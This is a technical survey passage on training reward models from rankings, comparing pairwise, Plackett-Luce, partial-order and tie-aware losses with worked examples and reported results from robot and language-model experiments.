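In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Evans and colleagues (2026) asked each scientist to rate five AI-generated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability, and turned the ratings into comparisons. A reward model trained on all the pairs reached about 90% accuracy on the training data but less than 60% on new data. They therefore kept only the four pairs of neighbours in each ranking of five, arguing that the other comparisons follow by transitivity.

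This looks like the overfitting that the InstructGPT researchers saw, but Bao and colleagues do not report trying the earlier remedy of grouping the pairs. The gain on new data may also have been small, since their chosen model levelled off at about 61%, close to the 61% of pairwise judgements on which independent reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other. It is also unclear how far the bias from using only neighbouring pairs applies here. The model learns all three qualities from the same four pairs, which can't be neighbours in all three rankings unless the rankings largely agree. If the pairs follow a fixed numbering of the hypotheses, their selection doesn't depend on the ranking and the bias disappears, but the missing pairs can't always be inferred by transitivity.

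*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits repetition directly by allowing each answer to appear in at most two pairs, so four answers give at most four pairs. The stated purpose is again to prevent overfitting, in this case of the policy.

Many projects that train a policy directly on preferences keep only one pair per prompt, the best answer against the worst. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) and *DCRM* (2025) both describe this as the conventional method. *Beyond Pairwise* generates five answers per prompt and ranks them with an existing reward model, and *DCRM* proposes another way to choose the pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests the choice of pair by picking seven answers at different points in the range of scores and training a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings.

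Zhao and Xia's result against top-and-bottom breaking applies less directly to these projects because it concerns estimating unknown scores from noisy human rankings, and here a reward model has already supplied the scores. The researchers want a pair with a clear difference, and they can discard the middle answers because a computer can easily generate more. Discarding the middle of a human ranking would throw away judgements that someone had already made.

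### From ranked trajectories to a reward for each step

A language reward model normally produces one score for the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the standard recipe applies the loss only at the answer's last token (tokens are the small units of text a model processes) and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. A robot usually needs a reward at every step, but a person who ranks whole trajectories doesn't evaluate the individual steps.

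Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, handle this with an algorithm called T-REX. Its input is a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. A neural network gives a reward $r(s)$ to every state $s$, and the score of a trajectory is again the sum of its rewards. For a winner $\tau_w$ and a loser $\tau_l$, the loss is

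$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{s \in \tau_w} r(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_l} r(s)\Big).$$

Each training step raises the reward of every state in the winner and lowers that of every state in the loser by the same amount. Suppose a robot lifts and carries a plate in both trajectories, then puts it in the sink in A, the winner, and drops it in B, the loser. The changes in reward for lifting and carrying cancel, while the reward for reaching the sink rises and the reward for dropping the plate falls. If all the better trajectories shared an irrelevant feature, such as a brighter room, the network could learn to reward that too, and only more varied trajectories would correct the error.

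A handful of demonstrations gives few pairs, so T-REX cuts them into pieces. In three simulated tasks where a robot had to move forward as fast as possible, each demonstration was 1,000 steps long. Brown, Goo and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step pieces, and labelled each piece by the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch. The smallest sets had nine demonstrations, which form 36 pairs, so each original comparison supplied an average of about 139 pairs of pieces. The pieces give the network many more combinations of states but add no new judgements. To limit overfitting, the researchers averaged five networks trained on different random pairs.

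Across these tasks and a set of Atari video games, agents trained on the learned reward often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. An agent that only imitates its demonstrations cannot improve on them this way. *TROFI* (2025) applied the same method, again with pieces of trajectories, to learning from a fixed dataset without new interaction.

### Summed reward or regret

T-REX assumes that the better trajectory is the one with the higher total reward. This was true by design in the movement tasks, where the researchers ranked the demonstrations by the tasks' true rewards. These experiments show that the method can recover a useful reward from such rankings, but not whether people rank by total reward.

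In the experiment by Knox and colleagues, regret predicted people's choices better. If the results of actions are predictable, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from state $s$. The formula compares what was possible at the start with what the agent collected plus what is still possible at the end.

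If the agent starts five steps from its goal in the earlier task, where each step costs one point, then $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. After two steps towards the goal, it has collected −2 and can still get −3 at best, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. After two steps in the opposite direction, it has also collected −2 but can still get only −7 at best, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret model therefore predicts that a person will choose the first segment with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.982$, whereas the summed-reward model predicts a probability of 0.5.

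The two models often give the same result for complete trajectories. If both trajectories begin in the same state and run until the task ends, $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ is the same for both and $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero. The difference in regret is then the difference in total reward with the sign reversed. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips, such as those Christiano and colleagues showed their raters.

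It also matters for T-REX, even if the rater ranks complete trajectories, because the network learns from pieces of them. In the example, a piece that heads for the goal and one that wanders off have the same true total. If the first comes from a better trajectory, the network can fit the label only by giving more reward to steps that make progress. This may guide an agent well, but the learned rewards no longer match the true penalty of one point per step.

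Regret is harder to compute than the sum of rewards, which needs only the states in the two trajectories. Regret also requires $V^*$, the best achievable total from a state, which depends on the reward function being learned. The algorithm therefore has to estimate $V^*$ again each time training changes the reward.

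## How can a whole ranking be used at once?

Splitting a ranking of four trajectories into six pairs counts one judgement as six. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best trajectory, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

### The likelihood of a ranking

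*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) derives the model from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the chance of choosing a target from a set is its share of the set's total strength. If the strengths are again $e^{r_i}$, and $r_k$ is the score of the target ranked in place $k$, a ranking of $K$ targets has the probability

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

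The product stops at $K-1$ because the last place leaves nothing to choose. With two targets, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

For the household robot's trajectories A, B, C and D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the strengths are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37:

| Choice | Calculation | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from A, B, C, D | 7.39 / 11.48 | 0.644 | 0.440 |
| B from B, C, D | 2.72 / 4.09 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
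| C from C, D | 1 / 1.37 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Whole ranking | product of the three | 0.313 | 1.161 |

*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a whole ranking does not determine a zero point for the scores either.

### Why the pairs give a higher loss

The six pairs from the same ranking gave a total loss of 1.242. The Plackett-Luce loss is lower because its probabilities for the 24 possible rankings add up to one, whereas the product over pairs assigns about 0.28 to cycles, which no ranking can contain. The lower loss doesn't show that the model fits better, since the two losses spread their probability over different sets of outcomes. With the cycles removed and the rest rescaled, the pairs give the ranking A, B, C, D a probability of 0.40, well above the Plackett-Luce probability of 0.313. This difference shows how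 counting dependent pairs separately produces overconfidence.

Plackett-Luce also avoids the excess weight that long rankings get when they are split into pairs. If all scores are equal, its loss is $\log 24 \approx 3.18$ for a ranking of four targets and 12.80 for a ranking of nine, so the longer ranking counts about four times as much, in proportion to the information it contains.

For the example ranking, one Plackett-Luce training step changes the four scores in proportion to 0.356, 0.098, −0.063 and −0.391, compared with 0.435, 0.119, −0.119 and −0.435 for the pairs. Unlike the pairwise changes, the Plackett-Luce changes are not symmetrical, because A is in only one choice, while D is in three and is never chosen.

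### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of choosing A rather than B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$, whatever else is on the list. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to *Preselection Bandits* (2019), Plackett-Luce is the only ranking model that satisfies Luce's axiom, which includes this property.

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) points out that if rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model, rankings of any subset of the items follow one too, with the same strengths. Rankings of four items and comparisons of two can therefore train one set of scores. This property also underlies the use of disjoint pairs, which *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) treats as independent comparisons.

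The Plackett-Luce assumption fails when two targets are nearly the same. Suppose the robot clears the table slowly and carefully in A, and quickly but roughly in B. Half of the raters prefer care and half prefer speed, so A beats B half of the time. Now add B′, which differs from B only in where the robot's arm comes to rest. Raters who prefer care still put A first, and the others put it last. A should still come first half of the time, but Plackett-Luce with equal scores predicts a third, because it treats B′ as an independent alternative.

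No set of scores fits these rankings. With unlimited data, the best fit depends on how much of each ranking one uses:

| Data used for fitting | Strength of A relative to B | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice only | 2.00 | 67% |
| Whole ranking, Plackett-Luce | 0.78 | 44% |
| All pairs | 1.00 | 50% |

Only pairwise comparisons give the right answer in this example. Using only the top choice makes A seem strong, because it wins half the time against two rivals. Using the whole ranking makes A seem weak, because coming first counts as one success but coming last counts as two failures.

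*RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that people's preferences for text violate the assumption. It gives an example in which a standard training pipeline produces egregious behaviour when each query contains four answers instead of two.

Using pairs does not remove the problem in general. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that when raters disagree, adding near-duplicate answers to a dataset can change the scores that the standard pairwise method learns. The method fits each answer's average win rate against all the others, so extra copies of one rival shift that average. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a test using a language model's answers to a single prompt and language models as raters, duplicates affected the weighted method much less than the standard one.

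### One noise level at every position

Plackett-Luce applies the same strengths to every choice, so it assumes that raters are equally careful throughout. A rater might choose the best two trajectories carefully and then rush the rest. If rushing doubles the noise, the rater ranks C above D with probability $\sigma(1/2) \approx 0.622$ instead of 0.731, and the fitted scores will tend to place C and D too close together.

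A temperature is a number that sets how random the choices are. Dividing all scores by a single temperature only rescales them, so it cannot account for a temperature that changes from one position to the next. Splitting the ranking into pairs does not help either, because the same logistic curve would apply to C and D as to A and B.

### Best first or worst first

The model also assumes that the rater works from the top down. A rater could instead remove the worst trajectory, then the worst of those left, until only the best remains. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) explains that this gives a different family of models unless all the targets are equally good on average. With the same four scores, and the chance of removing a target proportional to $e^{-r_i}$, the probabilities are:

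| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.146 | 0.115 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.115 | 0.146 |

The first row agrees only because the scores are evenly spaced. A rater who works from the top is more likely to swap A and B than C and D, while a rater who works from the bottom is more likely to swap C and D.

A drag-and-drop interface lets people sort from best to worst or from worst to best, and the finished order does not show which they did. This is a reason to prefer the all-pairs loss to the Plackett-Luce loss. In the models for both directions, the chance that A ends up above B is the Bradley-Terry probability, so the all-pairs loss is right on average for both kinds of rater, while the Plackett-Luce loss is right for only one.

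### The case for whole rankings

If the Plackett-Luce assumptions do hold, using the whole ranking is more precise. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for a simplified reward model. Its score is linear,

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a) \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is an answer, $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ holds the weights to learn. For a language model, this amounts to freezing the network and training only the last layer. Raters rank $K$ answers to each of $n$ prompts according to the Plackett-Luce model with the true weights.

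They compare two estimators. One maximises the probability of the whole rankings, and the other splits each ranking into all its pairs, as the InstructGPT researchers did. Both approach the true weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the whole-ranking estimator has lower variance once $n$ is large. The error bound they prove for limited data is worse for whole rankings because it grows with $K$, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

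Their simulations match the large-sample result. They drew three random features per answer and random true weights, then generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers. The error of both estimators fell towards zero, but it was lower for the one that used whole rankings, especially with nine answers.

The theorem does not put a number on the advantage, but one can calculate it for the case in which all targets are equally good. The variance with pairs, divided by the variance with whole rankings, is then

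$$\frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

This is 1.06 for four targets and 1.14 for nine, and it approaches 4/3 for very long lists. Splitting rankings into pairs therefore requires about 6% more rankings of four targets, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy. A small error in the model's assumptions could easily outweigh the benefit of using whole rankings.

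The saving also depends on using the full order. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies how to find the best item by repeatedly asking about small sets. If each answer names only the winner, larger sets need as many questions as pairs do, up to a constant factor. Asking for a ranking of the top few items reduces the number of questions needed.

Accurate weights do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. This happens because the data rarely cover some actions, so they lower the estimated reward of those actions. This applies to whole rankings as well as to pairs.

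### A robot experiment that favoured pairs

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in practice. Their method, LiRE, sorts short segments of robot behavior into ranked lists, one comparison at a time. They trained reward models on these lists with a pair loss and with a list loss, then used the models to train policies for eight tasks in Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects. The simulator's true reward supplied the comparisons.

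With 500 comparisons, the pair loss led to a higher success rate in five of the eight tasks, averaging 75% against 67%. With 1,000, it did so in six tasks, averaging 83% against 70%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the pair loss is more stable and usually better.

One task accounts for much of this difference. When the robot had to press a button behind a wall, the pair loss reached 79% with 500 comparisons and the list loss reached 18%. Without that task, the averages are almost identical with 500 comparisons, at 74.2% and 74.0%, but still differ by about six points with 1,000. The word "stable" is also debatable, because with 500 comparisons the results of the list loss varied less between training runs than those of the pair loss in six of the eight tasks.

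Choi and colleagues based their list loss on a comparison between two probability distributions over all possible orders, not on the Plackett-Luce likelihood. The full comparison takes too much computation for long lists, because even ten segments have over 3.6 million orders, so they used an approximation that considers only how likely each segment is to come first. This approximation needs a target score for every segment, and they spaced these scores evenly by rank. With four ranks and a maximum of 1, the targets are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The loss therefore trains the reward model to treat the gaps between adjacent ranks as equal, although the ranking gives only their order. The Plackett-Luce likelihood of the observed ranking needs neither a sum over all orders nor invented target scores.

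The pair loss was also unusual in using the reward itself as the strength instead of $e^{r}$, so that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ was $r_i/(r_i + r_j)$. With the usual exponential and 500 comparisons, the pair loss averaged only 46%, well below the list loss. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised that average to 75%. In this experiment, the choice between pairs and lists therefore mattered less than the formula for the strengths and the length of training.

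### Rankings from vision-language models

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. It replaced the human rater with GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Luna ranked three, four or five images of a Meta-World robot at a time by progress on the task. One reward model learned from the rankings with the Plackett-Luce likelihood, and another learned from the same kind of rankings split into all their pairs.

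Each run lasted 100,000 steps. After a warm-up, the system requested four rankings in each of 182 rounds, or 728 in total. The researchers also tested four separate pairs per round, with one request per pair, and an earlier method called RL-VLM-F, which makes two requests per pair. The table gives the average success rates over five runs, in percent:

| Feedback and loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
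|---|---|---|---|
| Three images, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Three images, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Four images, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Four images, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Five images, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Five images, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Separate pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Splitting the rankings did better in six of the nine matched comparisons and averaged 54% overall, against 52% for Plackett-Luce. The only difference that passed the usual significance test was for pressing the button with five images, where Plackett-Luce did better ($p = 0.045$). Correcting for the nine tests raised $p$ to 0.405. With five runs per cell and standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either loss.

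Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive with the other methods in every task, but this picks the best of three sizes after seeing the results, while the methods that use separate pairs had only one attempt each. Each ranking implied three to ten pairs, but the extra comparisons brought no visible benefit over separate pairs, which averaged 55% with the same number of requests.

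The choice of images seems to have mattered more. In a smaller test of opening the drawer, with one ranking of three images per round, random selection gave a success rate of 27% over three runs, and choosing images from different stages of the task gave 93%. Random selection can produce nearly identical images, and the prompt required a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". Ranking near-duplicates adds arbitrary preferences, and Plackett-Luce is also least reliable on them.

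### Why theory and practice differ

Zhu and colleagues assume that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, the features are fixed and the data are plentiful. Choi and colleagues used lists without random errors, and with 500 comparisons they had only about five. A vision-language model probably makes similar mistakes on similar images. Both robot experiments also involved training whole neural networks and measuring the success of the final policy, which can vary by tens of percentage points between runs. An advantage of 6% in the number of rankings would be too small to detect given that variation.

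The same pattern appears outside robotics. Katkuri and colleagues report that Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved that longer rankings can reduce the data needed under Plackett-Luce, but got better results and faster computation by splitting the same rankings into pairs. The evidence so far gives no strong practical reason to prefer either loss when all raters share one set of preferences.

### Rankings from people who disagree

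Whole rankings have a clearer advantage when raters want different things. Suppose half of the raters rank three trajectories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The raters then split evenly on every pair, as if nobody had a preference. But the whole rankings show two opposed groups, because B is always in the middle.

Procaccia and colleagues prove a related limit for pairs. With two raters and two answers, no method can always recover the raters' average scores, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, A would beat B 70% of the time overall if both raters scored A higher by 0.85, but also if one scored A higher by 10 and the other scored B higher by 0.4, which would make the average gap 4.8.

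Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, give each group of raters its own reward function. Their example is a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one holds cooked meals and the bottom one holds toys, so reasonable people disagree. The probability of a ranking is a weighted sum of Plackett-Luce models,

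$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, P_m(\text{ranking}),$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the share of rankings that come from group $m$, and $P_m$ uses that group's scores. The algorithm learns the shares and the scores together, without knowing which group produced which ranking. A group need not be a set of people, since a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

The rankings must be long enough to separate the groups. Myers and colleagues extend an earlier theorem to show that, apart from rare coincidences, unlimited rankings of $K$ targets identify $M$ groups if

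$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

Rankings of four therefore guarantee only one group, rankings of six guarantee two, and rankings of eight guarantee six. The condition is sufficient, so shorter rankings may sometimes be enough.

A simulation used 100 pairs of artificial raters with different preferences and collected 15 rankings of six trajectories from each pair. The error of a model with two reward functions fell as it received more rankings. With a single reward function, the median error hardly changed and the mean error rose, because the preferences in some pairs differed so much that one function matched neither rater.

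They also collected rankings from 50 people. In a Moon-landing game, 24 participants were told either to land softly or to stay in the air, and the algorithm did not see this instruction. Another 26, in groups of two, ranked videos of a real robot placing the banana. These studies tested how to choose the trajectories for each question. Choosing the most informative sets instead of random ones reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% in the game and 10% with the robot.

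Someone must choose the number of groups in advance, though one can try several values and compare the fit. The method also produces several reward functions instead of one. Training a policy to maximise a single number still requires a rule for choosing among or combining them, which the rankings do not provide.

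## What can be learned from an incomplete ordering?

Suppose a rater prefers trajectory A to C and gives no opinion on B. The Plackett-Luce formula does not apply directly because this is not a complete ranking, but the preference does rule out every ranking with C above A. The three remaining rankings are the linear extensions of the partial order, which are the total orders consistent with it.

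### Adding up the compatible rankings

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) treats a partial order as the event that one of its linear extensions, the full rankings consistent with it, occurred. The probability of the partial order is therefore the sum of the Plackett-Luce probabilities of those rankings. The table shows this calculation for scores of 2, 1 and 0, first for a rater who only prefers A to C, then for one who prefers both A and B to C but doesn't rank A and B against each other.

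| Ranking | Probability | A beats C | A and B both beat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.179 | – |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Sum | | 0.881 | 0.702 |

The first sum equals $\sigma(2)$, the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats C, so B's score does not affect it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses an example of this form to show that the sum neither fixes B's position nor requires unrelated answers to have equal scores.

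The sum can have too many terms to compute directly. If one demonstration beats 20 agent trajectories that nobody has ordered, there are $20!$ compatible rankings, or about 2.4 billion billion. A computer that added a billion terms per second would need 77 years, and training repeats the calculation at every update.

The chance of each choice depends only on which targets remain, not on the order in which the others were chosen, so an algorithm can save work by going through sets of targets instead of rankings. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers* computes the exact probability this way. The number of sets doubles with each added target, from about a million for 20 targets to more than $10^{15}$ for 50.

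Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, found a faster method for targets sorted into ordered groups. If every target in group $S$ beats every target in group $T$, the exact probability is a single integral,

$$P(S \succ T) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in S}\Big(1 - u^{\,e^{r_i}/W}\Big)\,du, \qquad W = \sum_{j \in T} e^{r_j}.$$

With A and B in $S$ and C in $T$, it gives 0.702 again. A computer approximates the integral numerically, and the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the group size instead of its factorial. However, ordered groups, like rank indices, cannot express every partial order, such as one in which A beats B, C beats D and nothing else is known.

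### Reward-rational partial orderings

Brown and colleagues replace the sum with a product that is easy to compute for any partial order. They call this framework, on which LEOPARD is based, reward-rational partial orderings. For each target $i$, the model imagines a choice from a set that contains $i$ and everything ranked below it. The probability of choosing $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{e^{\beta r_i} + \sum_{k \text{ below } i} e^{\beta r_k}},$$

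and the probability of the partial order is the product of these terms. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the feedback follows the scores, and can differ between kinds of feedback. A target with nothing below it contributes a factor of one.

For the full ranking A, B, C, D, the sets are {A, B, C, D}, {B, C, D} and {C, D}, so with $\beta = 1$ the product is the Plackett-Luce probability. Under Plackett-Luce, the product is also exact for some incomplete orderings, because it equals the sum over linear extensions whenever the targets above any given target are themselves fully ordered. "A beats B, and C beats D" meets this condition, as does "A beats both B and C".

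The condition fails when A and B both beat C but are unrelated to each other. The formula then gives

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = 0.881 \times 0.731 = 0.644,$$

which is lower than the exact 0.702. The product treats the two wins over C as independent, but if the rater happens to judge C harshly, both become more likely.

The error can be much larger for a failed demonstration ranked below many agent trajectories. Suppose there are 20 of these, and all 21 trajectories have the same score. The exact probability that the failure comes last is $1/21$, or about 0.048. The formula instead multiplies the probabilities of 20 separate choices, each one half, which gives about 0.000001. For a good demonstration ranked above the same 20 trajectories, the formula uses a single choice and gives the correct probability of $1/21$. It thus counts a good demonstration as one judgement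 and a failed one as 20. In training, Brown and colleagues rescale the loss from each source of data, which should limit the excess weight.

### The guarantee below log 2

The loss is the negative logarithm of the product, so each target contributes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \text{ below } i} e^{\beta(r_k - r_i)}\Big).$$

If the model scored any lower target $k$ at least as high as $i$, the exponential for $k$ would be at least one, and this term alone would be at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. A total loss below $\log 2$ therefore means the scores order every stated pair correctly. Smaller losses guarantee wider gaps between those scores. With $\beta = 1$, a loss of 0.1 means every stated gap exceeds 2.25.

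The guarantee requires the loss summed over all the feedback to be that small, and it rarely is. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 order A to D correctly, but the loss for that one ranking is already 1.161. If two raters contradict each other about a pair, the total cannot fall below $2\log 2 \approx 1.386$, whatever the scores. The summed Bradley-Terry loss also gives this guarantee.

In LEOPARD, a low loss means that each demonstration scores above the agent's trajectories. Brown and colleagues value this property because some plausible ways to use demonstrations lack it. One alternative requires only that the good demonstrations as a group be chosen over the agent's behaviour. Suppose a person demonstrates an excellent way to clear the table and a merely decent one, and the robot currently does neither. Under this alternative, a very high score for the excellent demonstration makes the loss small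 even if the decent one scores below the robot's own behaviour. If the robot has to learn the decent method before the excellent one, it may never learn either.

### When demonstrations do not belong at the top or bottom

LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does and failed ones below it, which adds many comparisons that nobody made. This rule holds if the good demonstrations are better than the agent's behaviour and the failed ones are worse, but that can change during training.

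Early in training, the agent may perform as badly as the failures, so Brown and colleagues made an exception for Cliff Walking. Each fall from the cliff subtracts 100 points, and an untrained agent can fall many times in one episode.

Later in training, the agent may match or surpass the good demonstrations. If a person takes 60 seconds to clear the table and the robot learns to do it equally well in 40, the ordering still ranks the person's attempt higher. To fit that ordering, the reward model must assign higher reward to slowness or to some irrelevant feature of the demonstration. Comparisons between the robot's own attempts may counteract this, but the method does not check whether an assumed comparison has become false. T-REX avoids the problem because it only ranks demonstrations against each other, so the agent can surpass them without contradicting the ranking.

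### How LEOPARD performed

Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm in four simulated environments. Half Cheetah and Ant are legged robots that learn to run, Lunar Lander is a spacecraft that learns to land, and Cliff Walking is a grid with a cliff beside the route to the goal. All the feedback was synthetic. The simulator's true reward determined the preferences, with random errors that followed the logistic curve. Agents trained on that reward supplied the good demonstrations, and agents trained on its negative supplied the failures.

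In the main comparison, each method received two or four good demonstrations and between 64 and 512 pairwise preferences. One baseline, DeepIRL followed by preference training, first learned a reward from the demonstrations and then adjusted it to fit the preferences. The other, adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), learned from both at once. The table shows the average true reward over 16 random seeds. For each baseline, it uses the best of several training settings in each environment.

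| Environment | LEOPARD | DeepIRL, then preferences | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD won by a wide margin in every environment. With demonstrations alone, it also led in three environments, but in Cliff Walking DeepIRL scored 849 (standard error 102) against LEOPARD's 580 (standard error 199), a difference that could be due to chance. The Cliff Walking figures exclude runs with very large losses. In the test with demonstrations alone, this removed three of LEOPARD's 16 runs and none of the baselines', which biases the comparison in LEOPARD's favor.

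Replacing half of the good demonstrations with failed ones had mixed results. It raised the score in Cliff Walking from 580 to 883, but lowered it from 5,020 to 2,870 in Half Cheetah and from 3,000 to 754 in Ant. The formula's extra weight on failures might contribute to these drops, although good demonstrations may simply be more informative about how to run.

These results support learning from preferences and demonstrations together. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because Brown and colleagues did not run LEOPARD with the exact probability or with the same partial orders split into pairs. LEOPARD also used the rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines could not use, and the researchers chose the amount of feedback based on how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. Real people's errors would be less regular than those of the simulated raters, and their demonstrations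 might be easier to surpass.

### Giving ties their own probability

A tie can be treated as a missing comparison or as evidence that two targets are equally good. *Modelling rankings in R* describes software for both. Suppose a rater puts A first, ties B and C, and puts D last. One package treats B and C as having a true order that the rater failed to detect, so it adds the probabilities of the two possible orders, ABCD and ACBD. With the usual scores this gives $0.313 + 0.139 = 0.452$, the same as if the rater had never compared B and C. Another package assigns the tie its own probability, which is highest when B and C have equal scores.

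Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two classic models of the second kind. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a rater declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$. With $d = r_i - r_j$,

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(j \succ i) = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

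$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}, \qquad P(i \approx j) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}.$$

This keeps the odds of a win against a loss at $e^d$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties never occur ($\alpha = 0$ or $\nu = 0$).

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good answers tie half of the time, which means $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$. If B scores 1 and C scores 0, the predictions are:

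| Outcome | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| B wins | 0.475 | 0.387 |
| Tie | 0.415 | 0.470 |
| C wins | 0.109 | 0.143 |

The simpler options are to drop ties or to give each target half a win, then fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Their effect depends on how raters produce ties. The true gap between B and C is 1, and with unlimited comparisons of this pair the fitted gap would be:

| Treatment of ties | If raters follow Rao-Kupper | If raters follow Davidson |
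|---|---|---|
| Fit the matching tie model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop ties | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Count ties as half a win each | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties wastes data but does no other harm. Counting each tie as half a win for each item halves every gap between scores when $\nu = 1$, which changes only the scale. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the gaps because only comparisons where the rater saw a clear difference remain.

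Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that the Rao-Kupper gap shrinks if raters have no tie button and choose at random when they see no difference. On average, this has the same effect as half-wins. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, the fitted gap is

$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

The correction always shrinks the gap, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, or 0.51 for $\theta = 3$. Small gaps therefore lose a larger share of their size than large gaps do. Collecting more data does not help, because the error comes from fitting the wrong model.

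### What ties change in practice

Discarding ties is common. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* does so, and Chen and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar answers before preference training.

To test the alternative, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Training a policy directly on both kinds of pair with the Bradley-Terry loss gave worse translations than training on clear pairs alone. With either tie model, training on both kinds gave translations of similar quality to training on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the original model.

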